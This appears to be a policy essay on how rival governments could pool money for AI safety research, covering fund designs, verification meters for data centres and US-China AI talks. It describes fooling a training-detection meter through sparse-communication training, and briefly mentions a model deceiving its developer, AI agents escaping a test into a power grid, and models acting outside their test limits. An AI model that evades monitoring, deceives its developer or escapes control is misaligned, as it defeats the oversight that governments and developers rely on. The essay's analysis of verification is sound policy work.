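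Rival states have shared the cost of research that was too expensive for one country, but the two examples Bucknall and colleagues mention were not about making a dangerous technology safer. They are the International Space Station, which the United States and Russia built with other partners, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France whose members include the United States, Russia and China. Most of ITER's members contribute mainly by having their own companies build parts of the reactor, which keeps much of the money in their own countries. Bucknall and colleagues also report that ITER is nine years behind schedule.

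Governments jointly funded the science centre for a security purpose, but that purpose did not depend on the results of the research. Even if the vaccine project in Siberia discovered nothing, the governments paying for it got most of what they wanted as long as its scientists stayed away from Iran. They would have less reason to pay for an AI safety project that discovered nothing. They would also have to worry more about who could use a successful result, because the centre's research was deliberately civilian.

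### How well do these cases fit AI?

These few cases are not a representative sample. Historians and former participants write about programmes that existed, while a proposal rejected within a ministry may leave only a memo. The cases therefore don't show how often governments rejected similar plans for security reasons. The United States took part in all of them, so they also provide little evidence about how two other rivals would behave.

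Governments had more control over nuclear technology than they have over AI. The American government owned the warheads and paid for the laboratories, so officials could decide what to reveal. Private companies own most of the strongest AI models, and their employees often understand the models better than anyone in government. INTELSAT is a partial exception to this pattern of government control, since Comsat was a private company, but Congress had created Comsat to help set up an international satellite network.

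The nuclear programmes also concentrated on dangers that both governments wanted to prevent, such as theft and unauthorised use. AI has some close equivalents, such as a criminal group using a model to make a biological weapon, which neither the United States nor China wants. The comparison is weaker for a model that escapes its developer's control. Governments disagree about how likely that is, whereas Russian officials already accepted that a stolen warhead could explode.

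The biggest difference between nuclear and AI safety may be how easily the safety measure can be separated from the dangerous technology. A permissive action link does not make a nuclear explosion larger, and a better fence around a plutonium store does not change the plutonium, but training on human ratings changes the AI model itself.

Some AI safety work is closer to the locks and fences, because a rival could learn how it works without learning how to build a better model. For example, a filter that blocks questions about bomb design works outside the model, and a method for counting the chips in a data centre does not make the chips faster.

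## Which shared arrangements could survive the security objections?

Governments could start with a fund that pays only for research of this kind, where a rival learns how the safety measure works but not how to build a better model. They have at least four other options, and none of the five removes every obstacle:

| Arrangement | Effect on security worries | Effect on free-riding |
|---|---|---|
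| A fund for research with little spillover | Avoids most of them | Little, because anyone can read the results |
| National grants under an agreed agenda | Each government keeps control of its money and secrets | Makes a missing contribution easier to notice |
| A fund among allies, with open and restricted results | Keeps rivals out, but the members still have to trust each other | Reduces it, because only members see the restricted results |
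| A fund among middle powers | Leaves out the two main rivals | Little, and both rivals can read the open results too |
| Matching or threshold pledges | None | Makes each contribution depend on the others |

### Research that a rival is welcome to have

Bucknall and colleagues rated verification, such as checking a developer's claim that it isn't training a new model, as one of the easier areas for rivals to work on together. Governments that worry about relative gains also have an unusual reason to cooperate on it. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit the training of very powerful models, both would have to trust the equipment used to check compliance, so American officials would want Chinese engineers to know exactly how it worked.

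People who want to beat China can therefore support this research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, sets out a programme from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Its aims include speeding up verification technology so that "mutually distrustful parties" can make agreements, keeping open the option of international cooperation on the risks of AI that automates AI research, and extending the American lead over China, partly to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. None of these aims requires a common fund, and the United States could speed up verification technology on its own.

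Fist and Khan's group also looked for measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger is small. A fund's security rules would not persuade governments that doubt the risk, but measures like these might.

Nuclear testing offers a precedent, in which rival countries first did research side by side, then pooled their money once they had agreed on what to check. From 1976, seismologists from both sides of the Cold War worked together on detecting underground nuclear explosions and telling them apart from earthquakes, largely using their own countries' measuring stations. Twenty years later, governments adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The organisation that monitors for tests now has a budget of more than $100 million a year, and the United States, Russia and China all contribute, although the treaty has still not come into force.

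The United States and China have no such agreement on AI. No governments seem to have pooled money for verification, though some may well fund it domestically.

### One grant, from the call to the published paper

Suppose ten governments start a verification fund anyway. The team in Nairobi asks it for €2 million to build a meter that shows whether a data centre is training a large AI model or only answering users' questions.

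When thousands of chips train a model together, they have to keep combining their results, which usually sends heavy, regular traffic between the servers. A trained model can answer a question using far fewer chips, so less data moves across the data centre as a whole. The meter measures how much data moves but cannot read it.

Security officials from each member country first get involved before anyone applies, when they read the draft call for proposals and agree on what it will exclude, such as work on military data centres. The fund publishes the exclusions, so the team in Nairobi knows the limits.

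The team's application lists its equipment, data and partners. A small screening office has 30 days to object, and silence counts as approval. The office notices that the team wants to rent 64 chips from a university in Seoul and checks whether export rules allow it. Scientific reviewers then judge the proposal. They don't need security clearances, because it contains no secrets.

A year later, the team discovers a way to fool the meter. A data centre's owner can split its chips into groups that train separately and compare results only occasionally, which greatly reduces the traffic. In 2023 Google DeepMind described such a method, DiLoCo, in which groups of chips got similar results while communicating 500 times less. Better ways to hide training from the meter could also make it easier to train a model across scattered data centres, so even verification research can have some capability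 spillover.

The grant agreement requires the team to report such a discovery to the screening office. If the trick is no better than DiLoCo, the office lets the team publish, because rivals can already read about DiLoCo. If it is much better, the decision is harder, and the members need to have agreed in advance who makes it.

The team then wants to try the meter at a public supercomputer in Finland. This is the most sensitive step because whoever installs the meter will see how the network is laid out, so Finnish staff would install it. The team would receive only the time and the answer, "training" or "not training", much as the Russian visitors to Los Alamos in 2000 saw only green and red lights.

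Finally, Finland gets 45 days to check the draft paper for confidential details it supplied. It can remove a map of the network, but not the finding that the meter works or that a cheat can fool it. Limiting removals this way should also preserve the American export exemption for publishable research, which generally allows a sponsor to check a paper for confidential information it provided.

Officials could delay this project at five points, but most of the secrets they would be protecting come from the trial in Finland. If no government offered a site, the team could build a small test network instead, though it would learn less. The project on water pumps had no such alternative, because its whole purpose was to find real weaknesses.

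### Is the safe research worth buying?

The main objection to a shared fund for verification research is that the research governments can safely share may not be the research they most need. A meter on a data centre can't stop a model from deceiving its developer. If nobody knows how to give models the right goals, the fund spends its money on the wrong problem, and ministers can point to it as proof that they are acting.

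Verification is also of limited use without an agreement to verify. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A treaty that needs the Nairobi meter may therefore be a long way off.

Supporters can reply that governments will need the equipment before they can sign a treaty that depends on it. The seismologists began their work two decades before the test ban. If an AI accident suddenly made leaders want an agreement, they could not wait that long.

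A fund for harmless topics doesn't have to replace other research. Britain could contribute to it and still pay for secret weapons tests at home. Some significant research is also safe to share, including work on detecting dangerous behaviour and on how AI systems interact.

This reply works only if the fund brings new money. Suppose Britain pays its €50 million by cancelling €50 million of alignment research. The world would get a better meter but less research on how to make AI do what people intend. The members could require each other to maintain their spending at home, although classified budgets would make that hard to check.

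### Separate grants under one plan

Governments that don't want to hand over money can agree on a list of research questions and pay their own scientists to answer them. The Belmont Forum, a group of public research funders, has supported environmental research in much the same way for more than a decade. Each government vets its own researchers and keeps its own secrets, so a defence ministry has little reason to object.

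An agenda for AI safety research already exists. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* cites the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere. The Paris Peace Forum's proposed roadmap for AI and cybersecurity would similarly guide separate funders. Canada already has a similar arrangement, in which its contribution to the Alignment Project funds only Canadian research.

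Without a shared research agenda, five governments might each spend €20 million on deception in AI models and nothing on how AI systems interact. An agenda lets them see the gap and divide the topics. If Japan promises to fund research on interactions and then doesn't, the others will notice. That puts some pressure on free-riders, but a government can still present research it was already funding as its contribution.

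Parallel grants leave out teams whose own governments can't fund them. If Kenya's research funder has no money for the agenda, the team in Nairobi gets nothing, even if its proposal is better than any project Japan and Canada choose.

If governments are held back mainly by fear of losing control, they should find this arrangement easy to accept. A government that refuses even to pay its own researchers for harmless work from a common list probably has another reason, such as doubting the danger or expecting someone else to do the work.

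### Secrets as a reason to pay

A group of allies could set up a fund that publishes some of its results and restricts others to members. This would keep rivals away from weapons and cyber tests. Leaks and originator control would still be problems, but one advantage of restricting results is that governments have to pay to see them.

A fund would have to restrict a little over 35% of its results to members before the first section's government with no security worries did better by paying than by staying out. That government gained €70 million a year by paying its share of a €500 million fund, but €108 million by staying out while the other nine paid. Suppose the fund restricts 40% of its results, and these are worth as much per euro as the rest. If the government stays out, it gets only 60% of the €108 million, or about €65 million, which is less than the €70 million it gains by paying.

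This solution reduces the good that the research does. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, for example, protects more people if every developer can install it. The fund would also have an incentive to restrict harmless results to keep its members paying.

A sensible rule for what to restrict would start from what rivals already know. Fist and colleagues similarly suggest that AI companies can publish general technical measurements, because leading developers in the United States and China probably understand these already, but should keep some recent breakthroughs private if foreign companies lack them.

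Pax Silica, the US-led initiative behind the San Francisco Declaration, might host such a fund. It has 26 signatories, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. But the declaration is a non-binding political statement about supply chains, and paying for safety research would be a new purpose. No allies are known to have paid for a fund with both open and restricted results, though a fund that did only secret work could exist without outsiders knowing.

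### Middle powers on their own

Middle powers could avoid the rivalry between the United States and China by starting a fund without either of them. LaForge and Orr's October commentary on middle powers suggested something similar. Astralis Foundation, working with Macroscopic Ventures, also calls for middle powers to do more. It gives Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore as examples, and suggests that such countries could act as independent evaluators and as neutral parties that check whether others keep an agreement.

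The two organisations expect to give out about $10 million, mostly in grants of between $100,000 and $2 million, and applications closed on 23 October. The money is philanthropic, and as far as the call shows, no government has contributed. It is for researchers, writers and others who want to work out how middle powers can influence AI and make it safer, so much of it may pay for policy work. The grants could help to design a middle-power fund, but their total is only about as large as the American testing centre's budget for one year.

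Some of these governments have the money. Canada's and Germany's grants to LawZero total more than €190 million. If the ten countries on the list each paid €50 million a year, that sum would cover the Canadian and German shares for almost two years.

NATO members have also pooled money for sensitive technology without the United States. The NATO Innovation Fund has more than €1 billion from 24 of them to invest in start-ups working on technologies such as AI. But it is meant to make a profit, which a fund that gave away its safety research could not offer.

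An arrangement among middle powers, without the United States and China, would avoid some arguments over secrets, but researchers would still need American companies' permission to study many of the strongest models. The middle powers would also have to decide how to split the cost, and each could still hope that the others would start without it.

Countries such as Australia and Singapore could also find it difficult to act as neutral inspectors. Both signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to reduce dependence on China. Days later, Australia agreed to talks with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister discussed practical cooperation with Chinese leaders, as The Standard notes. Both countries can evidently deal with both sides, but China might not trust a member of an American-led group to inspect a Chinese data centre.

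Middle powers may also fear annoying Washington or losing access to its companies' models, which could help explain why they haven't started a fund.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

A threshold pledge takes effect only if enough other governments make one, while a matching pledge grows with what others give. The United States has used a version of matching in health. US law has limited the country's contribution to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria to a third of the total, so it can give at most one dollar for every two from other donors.

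The threshold for starting a fund is hard to set because some governments may refuse to join on any terms. Suppose three of ten governments refuse because they fear helping a rival, while the other seven each gain €24 million from every €100 million the fund spends. If the fund needs all ten to pay €50 million each, it will never start. If it needs only seven, each willing government knows that the fund can't start without it. Each would pay €50 million and gain €84 million from the €350 million spent, so it has good reason to sign.

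If the fund needs only five governments, they are again tempted to wait. A government that expects the other six to pay would gain €34 million by joining them but €72 million by staying out. The best threshold is therefore the number of governments that want the research. The organisers don't know that number, because a government that hopes to pay less has a reason to hide its interest.

The organisers could begin with a threshold of ten and lower it after each failure, but a government that expected this would wait for the lower threshold.

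Threshold pledges don't address a government's fear of leaks, so they could help distinguish free-riders from governments that don't want the research. No government is known to have made such a pledge for AI safety research.

### What the United States and China have agreed to instead

The United States and China have agreed to continue a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, neither of which requires them to share research or money. They held the first dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and announced the further plans later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence".

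Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and enter the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might think the United States is attacking the grid. An American official could use a channel between the two governments to explain that it was an accident and tell them how to block the agents, without revealing how the model works or how the company trained it. Discussing such risks doesn't require either country to share its core technology, and each can pay its own staff.

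The United States and China both have reason to want a shared arrangement. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists recent cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot (Kimi-K3) acted outside the limits of their tests.

The channel still needs rules. In September it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then need a common threshold for warning each other, and probably technical staff to run the channel.

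On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would bring the dialogue closer to research, though it would fall well short of jointly funding new testing methods.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, VOA reports. Trump called at least minimal safeguards a good thing, then admitted that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the talks, but neither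 side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

The leaders' meeting was separate from the next round of the dialogue. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had confirmed that round for 27 November. Two searches found no report that the round took place, so it is unclear whether the officials met or what they agreed.

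The rivalry continued throughout. On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

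Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, VOA reports.

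Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, thinks the American lead helps. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he says Trump's confidence in that lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, although Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The two views are compatible if a confident leader will agree to talk but not to give up any of his lead. Such a president could accept an incident channel and still refuse a common fund for alignment research. Whether he would accept cooperation on verification is less clear, because an American government that wanted China to keep an agreement would also want China to trust the tools used to check compliance.
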